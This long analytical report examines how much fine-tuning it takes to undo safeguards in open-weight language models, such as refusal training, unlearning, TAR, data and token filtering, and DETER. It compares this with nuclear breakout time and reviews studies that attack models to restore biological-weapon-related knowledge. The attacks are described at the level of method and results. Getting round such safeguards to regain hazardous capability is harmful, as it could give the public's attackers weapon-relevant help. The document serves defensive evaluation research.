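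How much fine-tuning adds to weapon time depends on whether the other work must wait for it. Commey notes that the durations of sequential tasks add up, while parallel tasks take only as long as the slowest one. Suppose fine-tuning took one month and everything else took 12. The total would be 13 months if the other work had to wait for the restored model, and 12 if both could start together. A safeguard that doubled the fine-tuning time would add one month in the first case and nothing in the second.

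A safeguard could still matter more than this arithmetic suggests, because some people might never finish the other work without the model's help. Keeping the capability from them would prevent a weapon rather than delay it. But others could get similar help elsewhere. In Commey's model, an adversary gains a capability when they can either use the released model effectively or get an adequate substitute, for example through theft or another developer's release, whichever comes first. If a substitute will be available in three months, a safeguard that lasts three years gives only three months of protection against anyone who can get the substitute. Secret enrichment plants pose a similar problem, except that a person can use a substitute without having built any part of it.

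The time needed to restore a capability by fine-tuning can differ so much from the time needed to build a weapon that a single "breakout time" figure would invite confusion. A short fine-tuning time is little help in predicting when someone will have a weapon. Building one could take a long time even if the model's safeguard is weak, because laboratory work may account for nearly all of that time.

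### Why a pause is closer to the nuclear case

An agreement between states to pause AI development shares most of the features that made breakout time useful in Iran's case. The parties are known, and they need equipment that is expensive and hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination. Such a run can therefore leave evidence before the model is finished.

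Arms control already has ways to collect such evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states reported the number, type and location of their treaty-limited weapons and checked each other's reports with satellites and on-site inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main check on an AI agreement, with on-site inspections as a fallback. Its model is the IAEA's use of cameras and seals at declared facilities.

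Other governments could also act on what they found. In Gan's example, the country that had complied resumes its own development, while Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, cautions that having an agency like the IAEA is not enough by itself. But during a pause, governments would at least have a violator to confront and an unfinished project to stop.

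A public release is already past the stage at which such a response would help most. Daley writes that a system which detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and published weights are a trained and copied model from the first day. Breakout from a pause begins when a state decides to break the rules, whereas any number of people can start fine-tuning released weights whenever they like, often without breaking any agreement.

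Governments also have fewer ways to lengthen breakout time after a release than during a pause. In a pause, they could remove chips or lower the permitted level of capability, just as the 2015 agreement cut Iran's stockpile and centrifuges. A developer can strengthen a model's safeguards only before publishing the weights. Commey notes that American export controls on chips may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

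The comparison with a pause also has weaknesses. A kilogram of uranium-235 will be the same next year, but the computing needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. This is one reason they would restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors who count training operations would also miss new abilities that a model gains from more computing while it answers, which Daley points out can happen without another training run.

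A public release could also undermine a pause. If someone published weights more capable than the agreement allowed, every country would have a more advanced starting point, including those that had complied. The parties could try to restore the lost breakout time by cutting the number of chips each country may hold. That might slow the next large training run, but it would do much less to slow fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power.

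## How do researchers measure resistance to fine-tuning?

"Breakout time" could mean any of several intervals for a released model, but researchers can measure only fine-tuning time in a laboratory. Most use the same basic experiment. They take a model with a safeguard, fine-tune it as an adversary might, test it periodically, and record how much fine-tuning it had received when it passed a recovery threshold. The result depends on the unit, the threshold, the test and how hard the researchers tried to defeat the safeguard, so two studies of the same safeguard can reach very different figures.

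### The basic experiment

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the result formally. An attack, in their sense, is a complete fine-tuning procedure. The model's loss is a measure of its errors on the hazardous material, and it falls as the capability returns. If L(t) is the expected loss after t steps of attack A, and ε is the recovery threshold, then the recovery time is

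τ(A) = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε.

If the loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite. When an adversary can choose among several attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one.

Under this definition, a model's recovery time is always relative to a stated attack or set of attacks. Adding another attack to the set can shorten the time but never lengthen it. Because somebody may find a faster attack, a crossing time measured with one attack is an upper limit on how long the safeguard can hold. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of Iran's breakout time fell in a similar way once they allowed for better centrifuges.

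Some experiments end before the model reaches the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, when they stopped the experiment. This result gives a minimum number of steps only for the attack they used.

The interval between tests limits precision too. If researchers test a model every 100 steps, it may have passed the threshold up to 100 steps before they noticed. They also need to test the model's general abilities as they go, because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that the restored capability is of little use.

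### Steps, tokens and hours

The longest fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues shows how many ways there are to express the same amount of work.

| Unit | Size of the run | What else one needs to know to get hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | Tokens per step, and tokens processed per second |
| Tokens | 305 million | Tokens processed per second, which depends on the model and the machine |
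| Share of pre-training tokens | about 0.06 per cent | The length of pre-training, and tokens processed per second |
| Processor-hours | about 34 | The number of processors |
| Elapsed time | about 17 hours | Nothing, for this machine |
| Money | 34 times the hourly price of a processor | The price, and the number of processors |

Steps are the most common unit, but they are the hardest to compare because the number of examples per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to bring out biological knowledge by fine-tuning, in which the largest number of examples per step ranged from 1 to 128. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example in each, or 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues ran at most 500 steps, but with as many as 128 examples in each, which could make 64,000 examples, more than 20 times as many. Examples also differ in length, so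 the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text.

For the same reason, a step count cannot be converted to calendar time. The 10,000 steps took about six seconds each, so at that speed 2,000 steps would take more than three hours. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Both can be correct, because steps can be much smaller and machines much faster than in the 10,000-step run.

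Tokens are a better measure of how much material the model has seen, but each token takes more computation in a larger model. Some researchers therefore express fine-tuning as a share of pre-training. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of models with up to about a billion weights, the most resistant model recovered after 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of its pre-training. The run by O'Brien and colleagues used about 146 times as many tokens, but its share of pre-training was only five or six times as large.

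Whichever of these units they use, researchers usually count only the successful run. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi report the settings that reached the threshold with the fewest tokens. An adversary who had to find those settings by trial and error, rather than copy them, would need more fine-tuning than the published figure.

### Where to set the recovery threshold

Researchers can set the threshold for a restored capability at a fixed score or at the score of a model from which nothing was removed. The usual test for biological knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Its biology section has 1,273 questions with four options each.

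The warning line for biology in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a fixed score of 60.5 per cent on WMDP, the paper's baseline for human experts. A developer can choose a fixed score before seeing any results and use it for every model, but what it means for recovery depends on how much the model originally knew. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 53 per cent, so by this standard it had no capability to remove. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78 and 86 per cent. If a developer removed the knowledge from one of those, fine-tuning could take it past 60.5 per cent while much of the original knowledge was still missing.

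Glarou and Jaggi instead set the threshold at the performance of a model trained on unfiltered data. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, and count the tokens a model needs before it predicts unseen medical text as well as the unfiltered model does. The threshold therefore depends on what the model would have known without filtering. It does not measure how dangerous that knowledge would be, and a weak unfiltered model is easy to match.

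Testing for equality also requires a comparison model. A developer that uses unlearning can keep a copy of the model from before the unlearning. After data filtering, it would have to train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered data. Researchers can do this with small models, but the developer of a leading model would have to pay for the most expensive stage of training twice.

The choice of threshold is probably one reason results for data filtering differ so much. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the largest model protected by filtering alone recovered after about 0.1 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance for up to 305 million tokens. The models, subjects and fine-tuning data also differ, so it is unclear how much of this 3,000-fold gap comes from the threshold. But predicting medical text may be easier to relearn than answering questions, since a model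 can improve its predictions by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers.

Glarou and Jaggi's other results fit that explanation. They fine-tuned their two largest specially protected models far more than was needed to pass the text threshold, but these models were still worse at medical questions than models protected by filtering alone. A model can therefore count as recovered on one measure while still lagging on another.

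To reduce the effect of such choices, Glarou and Jaggi also divide each result by the number of tokens that filtering alone withstood at the same model size. This gives a ratio, such as 20 times as much fine-tuning, which is useful for ranking safeguards, just as breakout time was useful for ranking proposals on Iran. The ratio can't be converted into days without the original token count.

### Can fine-tuning undo the safeguard at all?

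Until recently, each group of researchers tested its own safeguard in its own way. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests, *TAMPERBENCH*, for models trained to refuse harmful requests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with extra defences from earlier research. Some of the tampering imitated harmless fine-tuning, and the rest was deliberately harmful. One method altered the model's internal state while it was answering, without changing its weights.

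For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 different settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They ruled out any setting that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. Without that rule, the search could select a model that complied with every request but had little general ability left. In one such case, the general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

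All 21 models could be made harmful. Even the most resistant scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the models of 7 to 8 billion weights without extra defences scored 0.86 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models each, and none of the resulting 21 models withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. Preliminary tests on two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar scores.

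The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used little harmful data. One defence, after Hossain and colleagues adjusted it for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it still failed against the full-strength version. A safeguard like this might stop accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, which partly supports Commey's assumption that safeguards deter opportunists more than determined adversaries.

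TamperBench's main score is the greatest harm an attack achieved at any point, so it does not provide a breakout time. A safeguard that failed after ten steps would get the same score as one that failed on the last step. The published results also cover only refusals, not filtered-out knowledge.

### What an area under a curve adds

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the whole course of fine-tuning. They test a model every 100 steps over a run of 500, on both hazardous knowledge and general ability. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the results over the run, which gives the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

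TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Here t is the current step and T is the last one. The TRI is the area under the curve when the product is plotted against steps. The product is high only when the model is both ignorant of the hazardous subject and still useful for other things. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the area over 500 steps could be as large as 500. The published scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have rescaled the run to a length of 1, which makes the TRI an average of the product over the run.

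Two models can have the same crossing time even if one regains most of the hazardous capability much earlier. In an invented example, both models pass a threshold of 50 per cent on the hazardous questions at step 400, then stay at 60 per cent until step 500. Before step 400, the first scores 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give, while the second jumps to 49 per cent almost immediately and stays there. If general ability is 0.6 throughout, the first model's TRI is about 0.41 and the second's about 0.29. With a threshold of 45 per cent, the second model's crossing time would have been close to zero.

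The curve is also useful when recovery is uneven. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes became safer again for a while during fine-tuning, so a model could cross a threshold more than once.

But the TRI mixes resistance with other properties. A model that answered 50 per cent of the hazardous questions and 70 per cent of the general ones correctly, and did not change during fine-tuning, would score 0.35. That would rank it second among the 11 models tested, even though it had never lost the hazardous knowledge and might have no safeguard. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which came first, had none of the three special defences in the comparison. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain its score, but they did not test this.

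The lowest score went to a model protected by Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed give its TRI as 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer. A broken model can therefore have a high safety figure, and multiplying safety by capability is a sensible way to penalise that.

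Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences between scores mean little, such as those between the three models that scored 0.316, 0.320 and 0.321. The TRI also cannot be converted into time, because it compares models over a run of fixed length and a score of 0.3 does not correspond to a particular number of steps.

### Why defenders' own figures run high

Researchers who design a safeguard usually report more resistance than others later find. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) investigated why by repeating the tests of two published safeguards, TAR and an earlier method by Rosati and different co-authors. It used only the kinds of attack that the designers had said their safeguards would resist.

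Repeating the same attack was often enough to defeat a safeguard. Fine-tuning usually presents the data in random order, so results vary from run to run. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, and the designers' published results fell within the range of those runs. But for each attack, the most successful run raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions above 60 per cent, close to its score before TAR. If an attack succeeds one time in five, a single trial will probably make the safeguard look sound, while an adversary who tries five times has about a two-thirds chance of success.

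Small changes to the fine-tuning settings, or running the same fine-tuning with a different standard program, also made attacks more reliable. Because a designer can test only some of the possible settings, an adversary may succeed with one that the designer didn't test.

For a safeguard against deliberate misuse, the worst result is more informative than the mean, which can hide a successful attack. The main table in the TAR paper reports the mean result against 28 "adversaries". Twenty of them were the same approach on the same data with different settings. Two used a cheaper form of fine-tuning, which the paper reports largely defeated the safeguard, but these two counted for only a fourteenth of the mean.

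Results also depended on the test format. An early version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on WMDP, the score expected from random guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this weakness but refused too many harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on material without the hazardous knowledge could largely restore TAR's score. The knowledge had probably remained in the weights, so the model was much closer to recovering it than the designers had assumed.

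Casper and colleagues report that designers across the field often claim their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers test them, the best safeguards withstand only several hundred steps. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

However, these two figures are in different units. Hossain and colleagues repeat the finding with "steps" in both places, which makes the gap look larger than the review establishes. At 64 examples per step, 20,000 examples would be only about 310 steps, and the claim and the outside test would agree. There was a real discrepancy for TAR. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that it resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but found that attacks of 1,000 steps could defeat it. The abstract of the published version, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight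 LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025), claims only "hundreds of steps".

Outside testers have also questioned results for data filtering. Rosati and colleagues prove that two models can behave identically and contain the same information, yet recover at different speeds under the same attack. In experiments on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, they removed much of the filtered model's apparent advantage. A slow recovery under one attack is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge itself is hard to restore, although these experiments ran for only a few hundred steps and do not show that filtering is useless.

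Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should resist, and compare this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A model's breakout time could likewise specify the attacker, the methods and the amount of fine-tuning. Unlike an opened safe, though, a restored model can be copied and shared, so other people could use it without repeating the attack.

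### How much a proxy test can show

Researchers use proxy tests to estimate whether a fine-tuned model would help someone build a biological weapon, because having someone try to build one would be irresponsible. The recovery threshold is therefore a score on the proxy test.

Models can guess some WMDP answers from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 32 per cent. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent. A model with little relevant knowledge could therefore score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and fine-tuning could raise its score by teaching it to take tests.

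O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions. On the remaining 868, their unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent and their most strictly filtered model scored 34.7 per cent. The gap between "removed" and "restored" was therefore only 8.5 percentage points, and the margin of error for a single score is about three points. To check whether filtering had merely left a model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, they gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice. Both scores rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity explains little of the gap. As a further precaution, they used a version of the test in which the options never appear side by side.

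A more basic problem is that knowing facts is only part of a hazardous capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that differences in scores on the chemistry part of WMDP do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemicals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes a similar point about biology, noting that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP correctly, yet in several studies the models tested gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone. Those studies date from 2024 and tested earlier models, so they are poor evidence about what current models can do. But they do show that a model can exceed the experts' score on WMDP without giving much practical help.

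Some researchers use tests that more closely resemble actual research tasks. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models trained on biological data and includes tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. It found that fine-tuning may restore harmful capabilities even after data filtering. Such tests may indicate danger better, but they suit specialised models, and their results are harder to compare with those for language models.

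Other researchers avoid hazardous subjects altogether. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine, so they could publish their full method and results without helping anyone build a weapon. But medicine is a very broad field, and dangerous knowledge may be only a narrow part of a field. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering out a whole scientific domain protects more durably than filtering out a niche topic. A safeguard that works well for medicine could therefore fail much sooner when the developer wants to remove only a few dangerous topics and keep the rest of biology.

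## How much fine-tuning have published safeguards withstood?

Published safeguards have withstood from fewer than 20 steps of fine-tuning to at least 10,000. The weakest safeguards change how a finished model answers but leave most of its knowledge in the weights. The most durable ones filter the training data to keep the model from learning the subject, although two experiments on such filtering gave results that differed by a factor of about 3,000.

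### Refusal training

Refusal training gives the least protection, because fine-tuning only has to undo the model's tendency to refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, cite research in which refusals broke down after "only a handful of fine-tuning steps". They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights in five ways, after which an average of 72.5 per cent of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. Three earlier methods for making refusals more robust did no better. Between 74.5 and 84.8 per cent of attempts succeeded against them, though two of those results come from other models.

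A version of TAR designed for refusals did slightly better, at 63.9 per cent, but the model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary version. These percentages were all measured after fine-tuning ended, so they don't show how soon the refusals failed. But all 21 models in TamperBench failed too, and it seems safe to say that refusal training alone gives a breakout time near zero against anyone who can fine-tune a model.

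### Unlearning

Most later papers compare their safeguards with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and these lists together make up the model's internal state. RMU trains the model so that text on a hazardous subject produces an internal state close to random, while other text produces nearly the same state as before.

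In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the unlearning method RMU cut a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent, not far above the level of guessing, while its general score fell by only 1.5 points. Fine-tuning then raised the biology score to an average of 64.9 per cent. With LLMU, another unlearning method, fine-tuning raised the score from 29.9 to 61.3 per cent. In an earlier preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues tracked one attack on LLMU more closely. In under 20 steps, the model's errors on hazardous text fell to the level the researchers counted as recovery. They add that such a fall often, but not always, means that test scores have recovered.

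Other experiments give higher step counts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that RMU withstood 50 steps of fine-tuning, but each step contained about 260,000 tokens on the removed subject, or 13 million in all. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier work that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps. They also tested circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that disrupts a model's internal state, and it quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless, unrelated text. Someone adapting such a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning accidentally.

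An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) helps explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, which is as good a result as one could expect from unlearning. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

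Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from something that its original training had left in the weights and that no longer showed in its outputs.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

TAR is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring hazardous knowledge. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with another method, then repeatedly simulates an adversary's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. An earlier version of this idea tried to make the adversary's errors as large as possible, but the errors were enormous only for the first few steps and then fell. TAR instead trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which kept errors high throughout the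 simulated attacks.

The simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, so TAR's usefulness depends on whether its resistance extends to longer attacks. In their August 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that it did, even against "attacks as strong as 5,000 steps". Most of the attacks in the preprint ran for 1,000 steps, the length at which Qi and colleagues later defeated TAR. In the published version of 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues usually used 500-step attacks and claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps".

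Even the published results look weaker when the attacks are considered individually. Across 26 attacks, the model protected by TAR averaged 35.2 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 61 to 66 per cent for four unlearning methods. Eighteen attacks left its score at 30 per cent or lower, but six raised it above 50 per cent. The most successful raised it to 68 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent scored by a model without any safeguard.

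TAR also made the model worse at other things, lowering its general score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three hazardous subjects that Tamirisa and colleagues tested. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR as a comparison in their experiments, partly because of this damage and partly because TAR needs a lot of computing. TAR is now mainly of historical interest, as the first serious attempt to make unlearning last.

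### Two ways to remove more

Lee and colleagues based a safeguard on their finding about fresh weights. It uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another and which developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models. If the developer applies unlearning first and then distils the result into a model with random weights, the new model learns the visible behaviour but not the hidden knowledge.

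This takes almost as much computing as training a model from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried a less intensive version called UNDO. It partly randomises the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. The more random the weights, the longer the repair takes and the better the model resists fine-tuning. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

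These results come from very small models that were trained to forget Korean or multiplication and division, and the fine-tuning lasted at most 500 steps. UNDO still slowed recovery when Lee and colleagues applied it to a model with 2 billion weights and tested the model on WMDP questions. But the model's general score fell by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model too little, since they distilled it on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

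Shilov and colleagues tackled the problem of filters making mistakes. One of O'Brien and colleagues' classifiers caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A less sensitive classifier would have let more hazardous text through. Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps the hazardous text in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for it. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights change. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

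Training on unlabelled hazardous text also tends to change mainly the reserved weights, because the model already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this with Spanish as the subject to be removed. A model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens ended up about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model. SGTM and a strict filter both withstood 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million biology tokens, about seven times as much as RMU. A filter that removed only articles classified as biology withstood 325 steps. The unfiltered model had seen about 137 million biology tokens, 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion training tokens. Recovery therefore took roughly two-thirds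 as much biology text as the original training, which is close to teaching the subject again.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues report the longest resistance, and for a subject much closer to a real hazard. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.4 per cent in a short final stage. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those classified as harmless. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

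The filtered models were still resistant when the fine-tuning ended after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards had withstood. The run went through the same documents twice, so it contained only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by also training models on false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess. Adding circuit breaking was more useful. Filtering alone cannot stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies, and circuit breaking made models worse at using it. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning when the researchers also supplied the text.

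O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think high-quality hazardous data may be harder to obtain than computing power, but acknowledge that nobody understands well how the quality of such data affects recovery. They also expect that other kinds of fine-tuning could restore more than theirs did, and Rosati and colleagues' experiments have since supported this.

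### Filtering single tokens

A filter that discards whole documents also discards their harmless parts, and it misses short hazardous passages in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. One version kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

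Their most quoted figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, describes the model before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure tamper resistance. An unfiltered model would need one seven-thousandth of the pre-training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

The gains under fine-tuning were much smaller. At the same model size, replacing medical tokens withstood 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, and document filtering withstood 1.5 times as much. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering was more than 200-fold before fine-tuning but only about ninefold under it, so a model can know very little about a subject and still learn it quickly.

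Glarou and Jaggi later compared the same two kinds of filtering, also with medicine. In their largest model, token filtering withstood only about twice as much fine-tuning as document filtering. This suggests that the ninefold advantage may not carry over to other set-ups, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because they removed different shares of the training text and used a smaller model.

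### DETER

Glarou and Jaggi developed DETER because even a good filter leaves some material on the unwanted subject in the training data. They first discard the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. They then train the model on the rest, but at regular intervals they apply an update in the opposite direction, which makes it worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. The ordinary training in between maintains its other abilities.

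With DETER, a model with about 1 billion weights had to be fine-tuned on 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about 20 times the 0.10 million tokens needed after filtering alone. DETER barely reduced how well the model predicted general text. It did make the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that the model was meant to retain, but less so than token filtering or RMU did.

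One of their side experiments suggests that a safeguard shouldn't be judged by how poorly the model performs before fine-tuning. They changed how the training software kept track of the two kinds of update, which made the model's errors on medical text far larger before fine-tuning. Nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the safeguard lasted no longer than before.

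Every safeguard the researchers tested failed within the amount of fine-tuning they allowed, and they call these amounts small in absolute terms. The paper dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test the method.

### Why filtering looks strong in one experiment and weak in another

Filtering alone still held at 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in Deep Ignorance but failed at 0.10 million in the DETER experiments. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which is a useful third case because it resembles each of the others in some ways.

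| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion | 254 million |
| Pre-training tokens | 550 billion | about 21 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Subject removed | Biological threats | Medicine | Biology |
| Main training text | General web pages | Educational web pages | Wikipedia |
| Fine-tuning text | Scientific papers | Medical papers | Wikipedia |
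| Test | Expert questions | Predicting medical papers | Predicting Wikipedia articles |
| Filtering withstood | At least 305 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Share of pre-training | At least 0.06 per cent | 0.0005 per cent | 2.3 to 2.5 per cent |

Scale explains some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used a larger model and about 27 times as much pre-training text. Measured as a share of pre-training, their result is a little over 100 times Glarou and Jaggi's, instead of 3,000 times. But scale cannot explain all of it, because the smallest model in the table withstood the most fine-tuning relative to its pre-training. Filtering alone also did not last longer in the larger models that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

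The choice of subject probably doesn't explain the gap either. If filtering out a whole field protects better than filtering out a narrow topic, as Casper and colleagues concluded, medical knowledge should have been harder to restore than knowledge of biological threats. The amount of text removed should also have made medical knowledge harder to restore, since Glarou and Jaggi discarded a larger share of their data than O'Brien and colleagues did.

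The kind of recovery threshold is a more plausible cause, since predicting text is probably easier to relearn than answering expert questions, but it can't be the only one. Shilov and colleagues also used text prediction, and their filters lasted at least 700 times as long as Glarou and Jaggi's did in a model of similar size.

Those two experiments differ most clearly in how the training text compares with the test text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model, which set the threshold, had learned mostly from educational web pages and received no extra training on medical papers. The filtered model did receive that training, so it could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had already learned the style of an encyclopaedia during pre-training, so fine-tuning could add little except biology, and the model it had to match had been trained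 on a great deal of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' result fits the same explanation, because learning to write like a scientific paper does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions.

The experiments also differed greatly in how efficiently they used fine-tuning tokens. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the settings that restored each model with the fewest tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues report the average of four runs. A single step in the Wikipedia experiment contained more than twice as many biology tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's entire run to undo filtering, so a recovery after 0.10 million tokens could not have been observed.

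Neither figure should therefore serve as the breakout time of filtered models in general. The figure of 0.10 million tokens is probably too low for a hazardous capability, since someone who wants help with a weapon needs correct answers, not just plausible medical prose. The figure of 305 million is probably too high, given what Rosati and colleagues achieved with a few hundred steps. To narrow the range, researchers would have to apply both thresholds to the same models and search equally hard for the fastest recovery.

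### Does a larger model resist better?

The answer matters because developers would want to use these safeguards on models far larger than those in the experiments. Glarou and Jaggi provide the most direct evidence for language models, having used the same procedure on four model sizes. The table shows how many millions of medical tokens were needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. They applied RMU to models they had already filtered, so the RMU column shows the combined effect of both safeguards.

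| Weights | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage over filtering alone grows with model size, partly because filtering alone gets slightly weaker. DETER withstood more than five times as many fine-tuning tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. Each token also takes about nine times as much computation in the largest model, so recovering the capability took roughly 50 times as much computation.

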